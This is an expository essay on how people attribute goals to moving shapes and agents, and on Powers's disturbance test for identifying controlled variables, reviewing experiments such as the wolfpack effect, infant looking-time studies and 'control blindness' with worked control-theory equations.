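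The effect also changed what people did. Darts pointing at the disc made it harder to detect a real pursuer, presumably because every dart now looked like one. In another task, participants moved the disc around a display where the darts in two quarters pointed at the disc and the darts in the other two pointed at right angles to it. Participants spent less time in the quarters where the darts pointed at the disc, though those darts were no more likely to pursue it.

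Random motion produces the strong impression of pursuit here, and people avoid a program that is not chasing them. They also overlook the stalking wolf as it closes in on them. A viewer's confidence that something is being hunted, however immediate, is therefore poor evidence of actual pursuit.

The darts are not random in every respect, because their orientation depends on the disc. If someone drags the disc to another corner, every dart turns to point at it, so by the working definition the program does pursue the result of keeping the darts facing the disc. It does nothing to bring them closer. Viewers correctly notice that the darts respond to the disc but misjudge what the response achieves. This is the third of the fugitive's problems, working out which goal something has, and the wolfpack display suggests that people readily mistake facing for approach.

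### Labels, bodies and speed

Experimenters can also keep the movement the same and change what the viewer thinks is moving. Oatley and Yuill (1985) found that people used more mental-state words for an animation with a title such as "Jealous Lover". Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, examined this more systematically with the two-triangle animations of Abell, Happé and Frith. In four of these clips the triangles bounce about at random, in four they do something together, such as dancing or fighting, and in the other four, one triangle seems to respond to the other's state of mind, for instance by tricking it.

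University students in Chile watched all twelve clips, each lasting 34 to 45 seconds, and wrote down what happened. The experimenters scored each description from 0 to 5 by its verbs. A description with no deliberate action scored 0, one in which a figure pursues a purpose by itself scored 1, and one in which a figure responds to what the other does scored 3. Descriptions involving mental states scored highest. In earlier studies using this scale, average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 for the random clips, 2.21 to 2.64 for the joint activities and 2.73 to 3.80 for the mental-state clips.

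In the first experiment, 46 students saw the original triangles and 38 saw stick figures following the same paths. Morales-Bader and colleagues expected students to attribute more intention to the stick figures. They did in the random clips, but the triangles scored higher in the mental-state clips. In the second experiment, 42 students saw the triangles introduced as people, "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y". They attributed more intention than the first group in the random and joint-activity clips, but not in the mental-state clips. In the third, 45 students saw stick figures moving unnaturally fast, at 23 frames a second instead of about 10. The higher speed lowered scores for the random and joint-activity clips but made no difference to the mental-state clips.

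A name or a change of speed thus mattered most when the movement itself suggested little purpose. Calling a triangle Mr. X adds nothing if it is already coaxing another out of a box, but if it is bouncing off the walls, the name gives the viewer a reason to find a purpose in the bouncing. The kind of movement had the most influence throughout. The second and third experiments borrowed their comparison groups from the first, so the differences due to labels and speed are less secure than if the experimenters had randomly assigned everyone at the same time.

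Some of the effect of labels may come from vocabulary. Someone who has just read "Mr. X" is more likely to write "the man", which fits more naturally with "looked for" than with "rotated". Morales-Bader and colleagues therefore counted the human nouns in each answer and found that they were associated with higher intention scores, most clearly in the random clips. Higher scores are hardest to interpret in those clips, because a student might have seen a purpose in the movement or might only have kept using the language of the instructions.

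Scores of this kind can also make purposes seem more prominent than viewers find them. In *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes*, Grossman, Torabian and colleagues (2024) had people label Heider-Simmel-like animations with single keywords, and used a language model to measure how similar the labels for different animations were. The pattern of similarities matched a model based on emotion most closely, one based on interaction less closely, and one based on mental states only weakly. When asked to sum up a scene, people seem to say how it feels more readily than what a shape believes or intends.

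### What infants expect

One-year-olds can't write descriptions, but infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, and experimenters can measure how long they look. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used looking time to test whether infants judge a shape's path by whether it suits the shape's goal.

The infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over an upright rectangle and came to rest beside a large circle. The animation was repeated until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new animations. In one, the small circle made the same jump with nothing to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, a movement the infants had not seen before.

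The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had only been responding to a new movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. A general liking for jumps doesn't explain the result either, because another group of infants showed no such preference after seeing the same jump when the rectangle blocked nothing and the jump was pointless from the start. The infants in the first group probably took the small circle to be heading for the large one and expected it to go by a sensible route, so the jump no longer made sense to them once the obstacle had gone.

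Gergely and colleagues' title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts reasonably on them. To find the second jump odd, an infant only needs to relate a path, an end point and an obstacle. Gergely and Csibra later argued that infants could do this without attributing any mental states to the circle. Formal models of goal inference make a similar assumption that agents act efficiently.

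The assumption is useful but can mislead. A walker who takes the long way round a park may be taking an efficient route to see the ducks. An observer who assumes the goal is to get home will find the route wasteful, when the detour is a reason to doubt that goal. In the animation, the infants had little reason to consider other goals, since the circle always ended in the same place.

The experiment resembles William James's comparison of Romeo with the iron filings, since both concern what happens to a path when an obstacle appears or disappears. If somebody takes away Romeo's wall, Romeo decides whether to walk straight across. The circle could not respond when the rectangle was taken away, because the experimenters had drawn both endings, one in which it jumped over nothing and one in which it went straight ahead. Removing the rectangle changed what the infants expected to see, so their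 looking times are evidence about the infants. Testing the circle in this way would require one whose next move depended on the rectangle, such as a circle controlled by a player or a program.

### Seen or judged

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people literally see purposes in such displays or see only movement and then very quickly judge that it has a purpose. In *Perceptual causality and animacy*, Scholl and Tremoulet (2000) argue that the visual system infers causality and animacy from what reaches the eye, just as it infers three-dimensional shape. On the rival view, people see only shapes, colours and motion, and then judge that one shape is chasing another.

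The philosopher Grace Helton argues in *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others* (2017) that we can see intentions. Her example is a viewer of the 1944 film to whom the small triangle and the disc look as if they are fleeing. Fleeing requires an intention to evade. A jogger who doesn't know that a curious squirrel is running after her has no such intention, so she isn't fleeing it. If the shapes look as if they are fleeing, then, they look as if they intend to get away. Helton means only the immediate intention. Her young nephew runs from her in order to be caught and tickled, but while he is running, his immediate intention is still to evade her.

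This impression resists correction. The shapes still seem to flee even though the viewer knows they are only shapes, and even people instructed to describe the film in purely geometrical terms struggled to do so. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after the viewer measures them. Helton argues that thoughts are different, because a person can revise a thought in response to contrary evidence, even if she often fails to. The viewer can't revise the impression of fleeing in this way, so it is not a thought, and the best explanation is that it is a visual illusion.

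Helton concedes that the opposing view is stronger than its critics have supposed. Motion cues might trigger a quick, automatic thought, which psychologists call System 1 thinking, and it could feel as effortless and immediate as seeing. A defender of this view could add that the film keeps supplying the cues. If a viewer dismisses the thought that the disc is fleeing and the next half-second of film triggers it again, she may find it hard to tell whether she keeps revising the thought or is unable to revise it.

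The earlier step is also open to doubt. Helton gets from seeing something flee to seeing its intention by relying on the principle that when one feature is an obvious part of another, anyone who perceives the whole thereby perceives the part. For example, anyone who sees a square sees a closed figure. But the principle applies only if the viewer sees fleeing. She might instead see one shape keep moving away as another approaches, a pattern that the jogger and the squirrel also produce, and supply the intention herself.

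Experiments have not decided between the two views. The wolfpack effect favours seeing, since people steered away from darts that faced them although the task did not ask them to judge whether the darts were hunting. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* seems to favour reasoning, because it found that chases do not "pop out" as a red dot does among green ones, where adding more green dots hardly slows the search. Each additional object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of identical colour, and people had to work through the display a part at a time. But having to search for something does not prove that one has to reason about it, since people also have to search for a T among Ls, even though they undoubtedly see the T.

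Attention also matters for Schultz and Bülthoff's dot. When viewers had a second task to do at the same time, the difference between fly and leaf shrank but did not disappear. This would suit a process that is partly automatic and partly effortful. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a model, in which a search across the whole display picks out movements that look goal-directed, and a slower, selective process then works out the intention behind them. If the model is right, purpose might be both seen and judged, with vision giving the impression that a disc is after something and thought working out what it is after and why. The labels in Morales-Bader and colleagues' experiments could then change what people said about a bouncing triangle without changing how the bouncing looked.

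People also differ in what they see or judge. Five of Schultz and Bülthoff's 56 viewers found the leaf livelier than the fly. *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the perception of animacy in moving shapes is related to people's spiritual experiences. Such a link would reflect differences among the viewers, since the shapes they all watched had no purposes of their own. Helton's account makes the fleeing disc an illusion, so even if people see intentions as directly as they see colours, they can see one where there is none.

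## Disturbance experiments: finding what is being controlled, and by whom

People can see a disc as fleeing when it isn't trying to escape, and they can fail to notice a wolf closing in on them. An observer who can interfere can identify a goal more reliably by disturbing the result that the behaviour seems aimed at and seeing whether anything counteracts the disturbance. William Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable, or disturbance test, works this way.

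### How control cancels a disturbance

Suppose a driver is trying to stay in the middle of her lane in a crosswind. Let q be the car's distance from the middle, d the distance the wind alone would push it, and o the distance her steering moves it. If the two effects simply add up, then

q = o + d

She steers according to the difference between the reference state r, which is the position she is trying to keep, and the car's actual position. The gain G is the amount of steering she produces for each unit of error:

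o = G(r − q)

Both equations hold at the same time, because the steering affects the position while the position affects the steering. Putting the second into the first gives q = Gr − Gq + d, and collecting the terms in q gives

q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Take the middle of the lane as r = 0, a gain of 99, and a wind that would push the car 10 units to the right. Without any steering, the car ends up 10 units off. With it, q = 10/100 = 0.1. Her steering contributes 99 × (0 − 0.1) = −9.9 units and so cancels 99% of the wind. The last 0.1 remains because, in this simple model, only an error produces any steering. A weaker controller leaves more of the disturbance in place:

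| Gain | Output | Remaining effect of a disturbance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 9 | −9 | 1 |
| 99 | −9.9 | 0.1 |

An experimenter can also calculate the gain from the effect of a disturbance. If a push that should have moved the variable 10 units moves it only 0.1, then 1 + G is 100 and the gain is 99. At this gain, the variable settles close to the reference state when nothing disturbs it, at 99% of that value.

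The equations give the value at which the variable settles, but not how it gets there. Suppose the driver read her position, made the whole correction at once, and then read it again. At 10 units off she would steer by −990, end up at −980, and then steer by more than 97,000 the other way. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed that the loop settles if the output moves only part of the way to its calculated value at each step. With a gain of 99, moving a hundredth of the way brings the steering to −9.9 in one step, while moving more than two hundredths makes the car swing further and further from side to side. A system with a high gain therefore has to change its output gradually, and an experimenter has to wait for it to respond before measuring.

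In one of Powers's experiments, practised participants used a control stick to hold a bar level on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down at random. They could see the bar but not the disturbance, yet the stick's position mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly, with a correlation above .99 in absolute value. The bar's position usually had a correlation below .1 with either the stick's position or the disturbance. A researcher looking for the cause of the hand movements might well dismiss the bar, although it was the only thing the participants could see.

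Marken describes the test as roughly the inverse of an ordinary psychology experiment. Most experimenters look for an effect of one variable on another, whereas someone running this test looks for the absence of an expected effect.

The output can also mislead a researcher about the participant. If the stick moved the bar only half as far, participants would have to move the stick about twice as far to cancel the same disturbance. A researcher who recorded only the disturbance and the stick might think that the participants had become twice as sensitive. Powers tried something similar with a stick whose effect grew disproportionately towards the edges of the screen. Most participants noticed no difference, but the relation between disturbance and stick changed to match the stick's new effect on the bar.

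Without a disturbance, it can be impossible to tell control from a simple reaction. Marken had a participant move a cursor to an upper target when it turned blue and to a lower one when it turned yellow. He compared a model in which the colour triggers a movement with one in which the person moves the mouse until the cursor is where it should be. Each accounted for 91% of the variance in the mouse's position. When the computer also pushed the cursor about, the participant had to move the mouse by different amounts to reach the same place, so the first model accounted for only 47% of the variance, while the second accounted for 87%.

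### Running the test

The basic version of the test, which Marken takes from Philip Runkel, has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling, preferably in a form that one can measure.
2. Apply disturbances that would affect this variable if nothing were controlling it.
3. Measure their actual effect.
4. If the effect is close to what physics alone predicts, reject the guess and try another.
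5. If none of the disturbances has its expected effect, conclude that the system is controlling the variable.

The second step requires a prediction, which is easy to overlook. A door that doesn't move when someone leans on it may be bolted rather than held shut by a person. The conclusion in the fifth step is tentative, since the next disturbance might succeed where the others failed.

Tracing what cancelled the disturbance helps to identify which system is in control. A flat may stay warm on a cold night because its thermostat turned the heating up, or because the neighbours turned up theirs. The temperature is the same in both cases, but the flat's own heating put out more heat only in the first.

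Powers adds that the experimenter should check whether the system has to sense the variable to control it. In his example experiment, the screen showed four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved the first and third bars one way and the second and fourth the other way. A participant chose one bar and held it steady while the other three wandered.

Powers identified the chosen bar by comparing how much each bar varied with how much it would have varied if the stick's movements were unrelated to its disturbance. On his scale, zero means no control and a negative number means the behaviour is stabilising the bar. A controlled bar typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute ones. Control failed when he covered the controlled bar with cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

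Powers then asked participants to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Most were baffled at first, but they found they could, for example, keep the first bar level with the fourth while both drifted up and down together. They could also keep three bars in a straight line or at a fixed angle. He counted 16 things a person could control with this one stick, though only one at a time. An experimenter who tested only the four positions would wrongly conclude that a participant keeping two bars level was controlling nothing, because each bar would be drifting.

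Another check is to block the system's means of acting. If the variable goes wherever the disturbance pushes it as soon as the experimenter disconnects the stick, then the stick's movements were cancelling the disturbance. The system's behaviour after the block can also be informative. In a tracking task that Marken put online, the computer secretly cuts the link between mouse and cursor partway through. The user's hand keeps moving in a way that would have brought the cursor back to its target if the mouse still worked.

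Marken interprets an observation of geese in the same way. A greylag goose retrieves a stray egg by hooking her bill over it and drawing it towards the nest. If an experimenter takes the egg away after she has begun, she keeps drawing her neck back. In 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen explained this as a fixed pattern of movement that runs to its end once it starts. Marken suggests that she is trying to restore the pressure of the egg against her bill. Both explanations predict that she will carry on without the egg, so removing it cannot show which is right. Changing how hard the egg presses while she is rolling it would be a better test, because only a goose that controls the pressure should adjust.

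### Two demonstrations

In Marken's demonstration "Detection of Intention", the user can move a sports car off its path with the mouse while three cars travel behind it. This disturbs the sports car's distance from all three cars at once, so a single push tests three guesses. Two of the cars continue along the path the sports car would have taken, and their distance from the sports car changes by the full amount of the push. The third changes course and stays the same distance from the sports car.

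The program picks the real follower at random for each round and sets its reference state to the distance it happens to have. The user can therefore play again without learning the answer from the cars' appearance. Marken wrote the controller in the program, so the demonstration shows that the test can find control where we know it exists, but not that people are controllers of the same kind.

"Mind Reading" reverses the roles. The mouse moves three figures on the screen by the same amount, and each figure also has its own slowly changing disturbance. The user chooses one figure and steers it around some obstacles without telling the computer which it is. Since all three respond to the mouse, they all move in a lively way, though along different paths.

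The program identifies the chosen figure from the correlation between each figure's position and its own disturbance, using the latest 200 values of each. To see why this works, suppose the user wants figure 1 to follow a path p. The mouse has to supply p minus the first disturbance, d₁. The positions are then:

- figure 1: p
- figure 2: p − d₁ + d₂
- figure 3: p − d₁ + d₃

Figure 1 goes where the user wants it to, so its position has no correlation with d₁. The user isn't correcting for d₂ or d₃, so they still affect the movements of figures 2 and 3. If figure 1's path and the three disturbances are unrelated and have equal variance, the position of each of the other two figures has a correlation of 1/√3, or about .58, with its own disturbance. Once one correlation is lower than the other two by a set amount, the program identifies that figure as the one being controlled, usually after about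 20 seconds, a task human onlookers find much harder.

The chosen figure never has to stay still. Its reference state is a path that the user makes up as she goes along, so an observer who looked for a variable that stays constant would find nothing. The observer can tell which figure she is controlling because its movements are independent of the pushes on it. The program does better after she has practised, because a clumsy user leaves more of the disturbance uncorrected.

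The program is also limited to identifying the kind of goal that Marken built into it. If the user ignored the instructions and steered the midpoint between figures 1 and 2, the correlation, on the same assumptions as before, would be about .41 for each of those figures and .63 for the third. The program would have no basis for choosing between figures 1 and 2, and either answer would be wrong. It would find a correlation of zero if it compared the midpoint's position with the average of the two disturbances, but someone would first have to think of testing the midpoint.

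### Who is keeping the gap

The disturbance test can also separate chasing from leading. Suppose A is travelling 5 units ahead of B, and an experimenter pushes A another 10 units forward, widening the gap to 15. A little later the gap is 5 again. Either B has advanced 10 units or A has fallen back 10, but an observer who measures only the gap can't tell which animal restored it.

If she watches the animals separately and sees B catch up, then B seems to be following A. It is harder to know what to conclude if A falls back. A may be leading B and waiting for it, or A may just be returning to its own pace without any regard to B. Pushing B as well helps to decide between these explanations:

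| What is happening | After a push that moves A 10 forward | After a push that moves B 10 back |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps the gap at 5 | B advances | B advances |
| A keeps the gap at 5 | A falls back | A falls back |
| Each keeps its own pace | A falls back | B advances |

In the last row, neither animal is controlling the gap, but it returns to 5 both times as a side effect of each animal keeping to its own pace. Hiding each animal from the other would be a further check. If B needs to see A to follow it, the gap should drift once A is out of sight.

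Nobody can run the disturbance test on the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film, because their movements are already fixed. If an editor moved the disc to another corner in the finished frames, the large triangle would still rush at the original corner.

The two animals may also both be controlling the gap, and they may disagree about how large it should be. Suppose that A acts to keep a gap of 8 and B a gap of 5, and each has a gain of 99. Both outputs now affect the gap:

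q = 99(8 − q) + 99(5 − q) + d

so that

q = (1287 + d)/199

With no disturbance, the gap settles at about 6.47, which is neither A's goal nor B's. A disturbance of 10 moves it only to about 6.52. Either animal alone would have let the gap change by 0.1, twice as much as the two together. The test therefore detects strong control, but an observer who assumes the stable value is the goal will report a goal that neither animal has.

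Their outputs show the conflict. When the gap is held at 6.47, A's output is about +152 and B's is about −145, although A could keep a gap of nearly 8 by itself with an output of just under 8. Blocking one of them would reveal the other's goal. If B could no longer act, the gap would settle at 7.92, and if A could no longer act, at 4.95. Real animals would probably tire or reach their top speed long before producing outputs this large, and the gap would then shift towards the goal of whichever could keep going.

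Two goals of one person can also conflict in this way. Marken says that therapists informally use a form of the test when they talk with clients, and that conflicting purposes may be why a client is in therapy.

### What a fielder controls when catching a ball

Running to catch a high ball is clearly purposeful, and the fielder's broad goal is no mystery. Researchers disagree about which aspect of what she sees she is controlling while she runs. Marken describes three candidates:

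- **The shape of the ball's path across her field of view.** She may run so that its upward and sideways movements stay in a constant ratio, which makes the path a straight line.
- **The optical acceleration of the ball.** She may run so that its image neither speeds up nor slows down.
- **The optical velocity of the ball.** She may run so that its image keeps rising at one particular speed.

We can't tell what a running fielder is controlling just by watching how the ball looks to her, because her running changes how it looks. Marken showed this with a simulated fielder that controlled the upward velocity of the ball's image and its sideways displacement from straight ahead. When the simulated fielder chased balls that were going over its head, the image followed a nearly straight path, as if the fielder were controlling straightness. Replotted another way, the same flights showed the acceleration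 that other researchers had taken as the cue fielders use, but the simulated fielder was using neither straightness nor acceleration.

Marken then pushed the simulated ball from side to side in flight, as a strong gusty wind might. If the simulated fielder had been controlling the straightness of the path, it would have compensated. Instead the path bent with the disturbance, and the correlation between the disturbance and the sideways movement of the image was .98. Marken had written the simulation, so he already knew that the fielder was not controlling straightness, and the test gave the correct result.

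Researchers can test real pursuers in the same way, using objects that fly irregularly. In a 2004 experiment that Marken describes, Shaffer, Krauchunas, Eddy and McBeath had dogs chase Frisbees. A dog that was keeping the optical path straight should have done so despite the swerves, but the paths were far from straight, which counts against a single straight path as the controlled variable. The researchers proposed instead that the dogs keep the path straight for a stretch at a time and start a new straight line when they have to. This revised idea is harder to rule out, because enough short lines can approximate almost any curve.

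In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose flights are also unpredictable, and continuously recorded the positions of pursuer and helicopter. They compared the pursuers' movements with those of models that controlled different variables. According to Marken, a model that controlled optical velocity accounted for 93% of the variance in the pursuers' movements, while one that controlled optical acceleration accounted for 75%. He takes this as strong support for the view that the pursuers were controlling optical velocity.

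Shaffer and colleagues are more cautious in the joint paper. They ruled out the acceleration model and found that the velocity model best matched how people moved over the ground, while the model with straight-line segments best matched the paths that the helicopters traced across the pursuers' view. They call for more research to distinguish these two models.

As the 75% also shows, a model can predict behaviour fairly well while getting the goal wrong. If an image moves at a constant speed, its acceleration is zero, so anyone who controls the velocity will keep the acceleration near zero as a side effect. *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a demonstration on Marken's website, shows this in a simulated fielder. A second simulated fielder that controls only acceleration can hold it near zero while the image rises at the wrong speed, and it misses balls that the first one catches. Those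 misses make it a less likely model of good fielders, though human fielders also miss.

### Where the test runs into difficulty

Velocity and acceleration are hard to separate because it is difficult to disturb one without disturbing the other. Marken met the same problem in a simpler task, in which people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down some way to one side. Moving the target up disturbs both the vertical distance between the two and the angle of an imaginary line from the cursor to the target, so people might be controlling the distance or keeping the line horizontal.

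The sideways separation affects only the angle. If the target is 2 cm higher than the cursor, the line between them slopes at 45° when they are 2 cm apart sideways but at less than 6° when they are 20 cm apart. Someone who controls the angle should therefore make larger vertical errors as the separation grows. Two participants did, and a model that controlled the angle fitted this decline in accuracy with a squared correlation of .99, compared with .51 for a model that controlled the distance.

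Marken then revised the distance model to assume that people fail to notice small vertical errors when the two objects are far apart. With four adjustable numbers for this, it matched people's overall accuracy as well as the angle model did with one. The angle model still matched the cursor's moment-to-moment movements more closely. These results favour the angle model, but only two people took part, one of whom had written the tracking program. A more realistic account of how people judge vertical distances across a wide gap might also improve the distance model further.

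A disturbance can also be too strong. Powers describes control as keeping a variable where it should be "against any normal kind of disturbance", and every control system has limits. Suppose the driver in the crosswind can offset at most 6 units by steering. A wind of 5 leaves her 0.05 units from the middle of the lane, but a wind of 10 leaves her 4 units off. An experimenter who used only the stronger wind would think she controlled her position poorly. Fast disturbances cause the same problem, because the variable moves before the response arrives. Powers kept the random pushes in his experiments slow, with little variation faster than one cycle every five seconds.

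Goals can change during a test. If the driver decides to move 10 units to the right just as a wind of 10 starts to blow from the left, her reference state becomes 10 and the formula gives (99 × 10 + 10)/100 = 10. The wind takes her where she wants to go, so she does not steer. The car moves as far as the wind alone would push it, and an observer who did not know about her decision would conclude that she was not controlling its position.

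People often change one goal to achieve another. In Marken's example, how close a man wants to be to a woman depends on whether he hopes to marry her or get a job from her. If she is cold towards him and he does nothing about it, he may not care how close they are, or he may want the distance. If he wants the distance, being unusually warm to him would be a better test, because he might then back away. A person who fails to resist one disturbance to a variable may therefore still be controlling it, so an experimenter needs to vary the size, direction and timing of the disturbances.

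The hardest variables to test are those that nobody knows how to measure. An experimenter can test whether a man is keeping a certain distance from other people by walking up to him and seeing whether he backs away. Marken suggests similarly testing whether someone is protecting her self-respect by slipping mildly disrespectful remarks into a conversation and watching for anger or contradiction. But she may contradict a remark only because it is false, or get angry to end the conversation. The experimenter also has no independent way to calculate how much a remark would have lowered her self-respect if she had not responded, and so cannot compare that with the actual effect.

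The same applies to the honesty of a communication. It is easy to shout "liar" after someone's statement, but hard to say how much that changes the honesty of the exchange. Marken proposes using ratings and similar methods here. He cites Robertson and colleagues (1999), who represented people's self-image with cards showing adjectives that described them, and used adjectives that did not describe them as disturbances. This at least specifies the variable and the disturbance before the person responds. A researcher would also have to decide in advance which responses count as resistance, since otherwise anger, argument and silence could all be taken as proof of the same goal.

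## Accuracy studies: how often observers identify the real goal

The large triangle in Heider and Simmel's film has no goal, so researchers can't use the film to measure how often people identify a goal correctly. For that, they need behaviour with a real goal, and they need to know the goal so they can score people's answers.

The simplest way to establish the real goal is to tell a person what to do and hide the instruction from the observers, although the person may misunderstand it or end up pursuing something slightly different. A researcher can also put people in situations that give them different aims. In an experiment described in *An action-observation method for studying social perception*, actors reached for a block in a tower-building task, either cooperating or competing, and observers tried to tell which from the hand movements.

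With a programmed agent, the researcher knows the rules exactly but may still have to decide what to call the goal. In the wolfpack display, for example, the darts turn to face a disc, and one viewer might describe this as aiming at the disc while another might describe it as watching the disc.

Marken objects that researchers have often scored judgements of intention by appearances, counting an answer as correct if the behaviour looked deliberate. He proposes using the disturbance test instead. That test has to start from a guess about the goal, so it works best when the experimenter tells the person what to control, then disturbs it to check that the person is controlling it.

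### The knot and the dot

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, tested viewers with a demonstration that Powers described in 1973. Two rubber bands, joined by a knot, lie against a whiteboard with a dot on it. A volunteer on the left and a demonstrator on the right each hold a pen in the loop of their own band, so that the pens stretch the bands and draw on the board. The demonstrator has secretly told the volunteer to keep the knot over the dot. Each time the demonstrator pulls the knot one way, the volunteer has to pull it back, and the volunteer's pen leaves a line that looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

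The researchers showed a 32-second video of this and asked viewers to write down what the person on the left had been told to do. They ran three studies, all with the same video:

| Study | Viewers | Guidance before the video | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at university open days | 102 | There is a rubber band between the pens | 0 |
| 2, online | 203 who had not seen the demonstration before | The band has a knot in the middle | 26 (13%) |
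| 3, at an open day | 40 | Watch the knot as closely as possible | 5 (12.5%) |
| 3, at an open day | 39 | Watch the volunteer's pen as closely as possible | 4 (10%) |

Altogether, 35 of 384 viewers (9%) identified the volunteer's real goal. Most of the others thought the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite of what he did. Their guesses at the drawing included a horse, a map of Crete and the volunteer's own name. A few thought the volunteer was trying to stop the demonstrator from drawing, or just letting the pen glide. Willett and colleagues call this failure to notice what someone is controlling "control blindness".

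Drawing is an understandable guess, because people who hold pens to whiteboards are usually writing or drawing, and the line is the most visible thing the volunteer produces. When the volunteer succeeds at the real task, the knot hardly moves, which is easy to overlook. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that when an action has no effect on the outside world, as in dancing, adults take the movements themselves to be the goal. A viewer who has not noticed the knot is in a similar position. In *Mind Misreading*, the philosopher Shannon Spaulding lists applying the wrong model to a situation among the common causes of error about other people's minds. A viewer who thinks of the whiteboard as a place for pictures makes this kind of error.

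The report of study 1 gives the number of viewers as 102 in one place and 104 in another. It also states that 75% of them, or 87 people, found the right answer believable once they heard it, but 87 is about 85% of either total. These inconsistencies don't affect the finding that nobody guessed the instruction.

It is puzzling that nine of 79 viewers were right in study 3, when none of 102 were right in study 1. Even the study 3 viewers who were watching the pen did better than those in study 1. If each viewer in study 1 had had a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability of no right answers would have been about 1 in 46,000. The coders may have been more generous in study 3, where they sorted answers only into right and wrong. In the earlier studies, they had a separate category for mixed answers, such as "draw something and keep the knot in the center as much as he can". The audiences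 may also have differed. Most people evidently get this video wrong, but it is hard to say whether one viewer in ten gets it right or almost none.

Willett and colleagues conclude from study 3 that inattention is not the cause, since directing viewers to the knot hardly helped. But the instruction only partly worked. Viewers told to watch the knot rated their time looking at it at 4.8 out of 10 on average, and their time looking at the pen at 4.3. The groups were also small, so the results are compatible with an advantage of up to about 16 percentage points for watching the knot. Even that advantage would leave most of the knot-watchers wrong, so the conclusion is probably correct for the majority.

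After giving their own answers in the first two studies, viewers read that the volunteer might be keeping the knot over the dot, watched the video again and rated how likely this was. In study 2, 68% rated it at least 4 out of 5, which suggests that many people can recognise the goal but don't think of it themselves. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also given some viewers a false explanation, such as that the volunteer was mirroring the other pen, because we don't know how many would have believed that just as readily.

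### What the computer model can prove

To support their claim about the volunteer's real goal, Willett and colleagues built a model that controls nothing but the position of the knot. Let v be the position of the volunteer's pen, d the position of the demonstrator's pen and k the position of the knot. In the model, the two pens' effects add up:

k = v + d

This applies separately to sideways and vertical movement. At each step, the model changes v by

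s[G(r − k) − v]

where r is the reference position for the knot, G is the gain and s makes the pen move gradually. The researchers took the demonstrator's movements from the video and adjusted s, G and r in each direction until the model's pen followed the volunteer's as closely as possible. The two paths had a correlation of .98, and the typical error was about 3% of the range over which the volunteer's pen moved.

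The best value of r was 32 pixels to the left of the dot and 10 pixels away from it vertically. Setting r to the dot's position more than doubled the error, to 7%. Willett and colleagues attribute the offset to parallax, since the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and the knot looked centred when it was a little to one side. This explanation fits the idea that people control what they perceive. But the paper places the knot above the dot in one sentence and below it in another, which makes it hard to check the explanation against where the volunteer was standing.

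They conclude that the volunteer's only goal was to keep the knot over the dot, and that the drawing and the mirroring were side effects. The model's pen also mirrors the demonstrator's, but they point out that the model has no information about the demonstrator's pen, so it could not have intended to mirror it.

The good fit can't establish this, for a reason that Willett and colleagues do not discuss but that follows from their equations. Replacing k with v + d, the change in the model's pen at each step becomes

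s[Gr − Gd − (1 + G)v]

Now suppose that another volunteer takes no interest in the knot and simply does the opposite of the demonstrator, with a slight delay. The change in this volunteer's pen at each step is

m(c − ad − v)

Here a is how far the volunteer moves for each unit that the demonstrator moves, c is the point around which the movements are mirrored, and m is how quickly the volunteer responds. If m = s(1 + G), a = G/(1 + G) and c = Gr/(1 + G), the two expressions are identical, so the two models predict the same pen position at every moment and both have a correlation of .98 with the real movements. With a gain of G = 99, for example, the volunteer moves 0.99 cm left for each 1 cm that the demonstrator moves right.

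The argument based on what information the model lacks also applies in reverse. A mirroring model has no information about the knot, yet the knot stays almost still, so one could equally call the still knot a side effect of mirroring.

A third pull on the knot would help show whether a volunteer is keeping it on the dot or mirroring the demonstrator. Suppose somebody ties a thread to the knot, and the thread's pull simply adds to the other two. If the demonstrator moves 10 cm to the right while the thread pulls the knot 4 cm to the left, a volunteer who is keeping the knot on the dot needs to move only 6 cm to the left. A volunteer who is mirroring the demonstrator still moves 10 cm to the left, and the knot ends up 4 cm from the dot. Hiding the demonstrator's pen would also help, since only a volunteer who is mirroring the pen needs to see it.

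None of this makes it likely that the volunteer in the video was mirroring. The volunteer was told to hold the knot over the dot, and we have no reason to think they ignored the instruction. But we have to rely on the instruction to establish the real goal, because the model shows only that the movements are consistent with it.

Some of the viewers' wrong answers are more understandable than others. "Do the opposite of the person on the right" predicts the pen's path as well as the correct answer does. The evidence against it is the knot's position over a marked dot, since mirroring would hold the knot wherever it started. A viewer who says the person is drawing a horse has made a bigger mistake, because drawing a horse doesn't require reversing every movement of the other pen. Willett and colleagues count both answers as control blindness.

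### Picking one moving figure out of three

Marken tested human observers on his "Mind Reading" demonstration, in which one person's mouse moves three figures but the person is steering only one. He did the steering himself and chose an arbitrary path so that its shape would not reveal which figure he was steering. Six observers each had 20 trials, with about 20 seconds per trial to pick the figure.

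Guessing would be right a third of the time. Four of the six observers did no better, while the other two were right on about 65% of their trials. Marken concludes that people attribute intentions readily but not very accurately.

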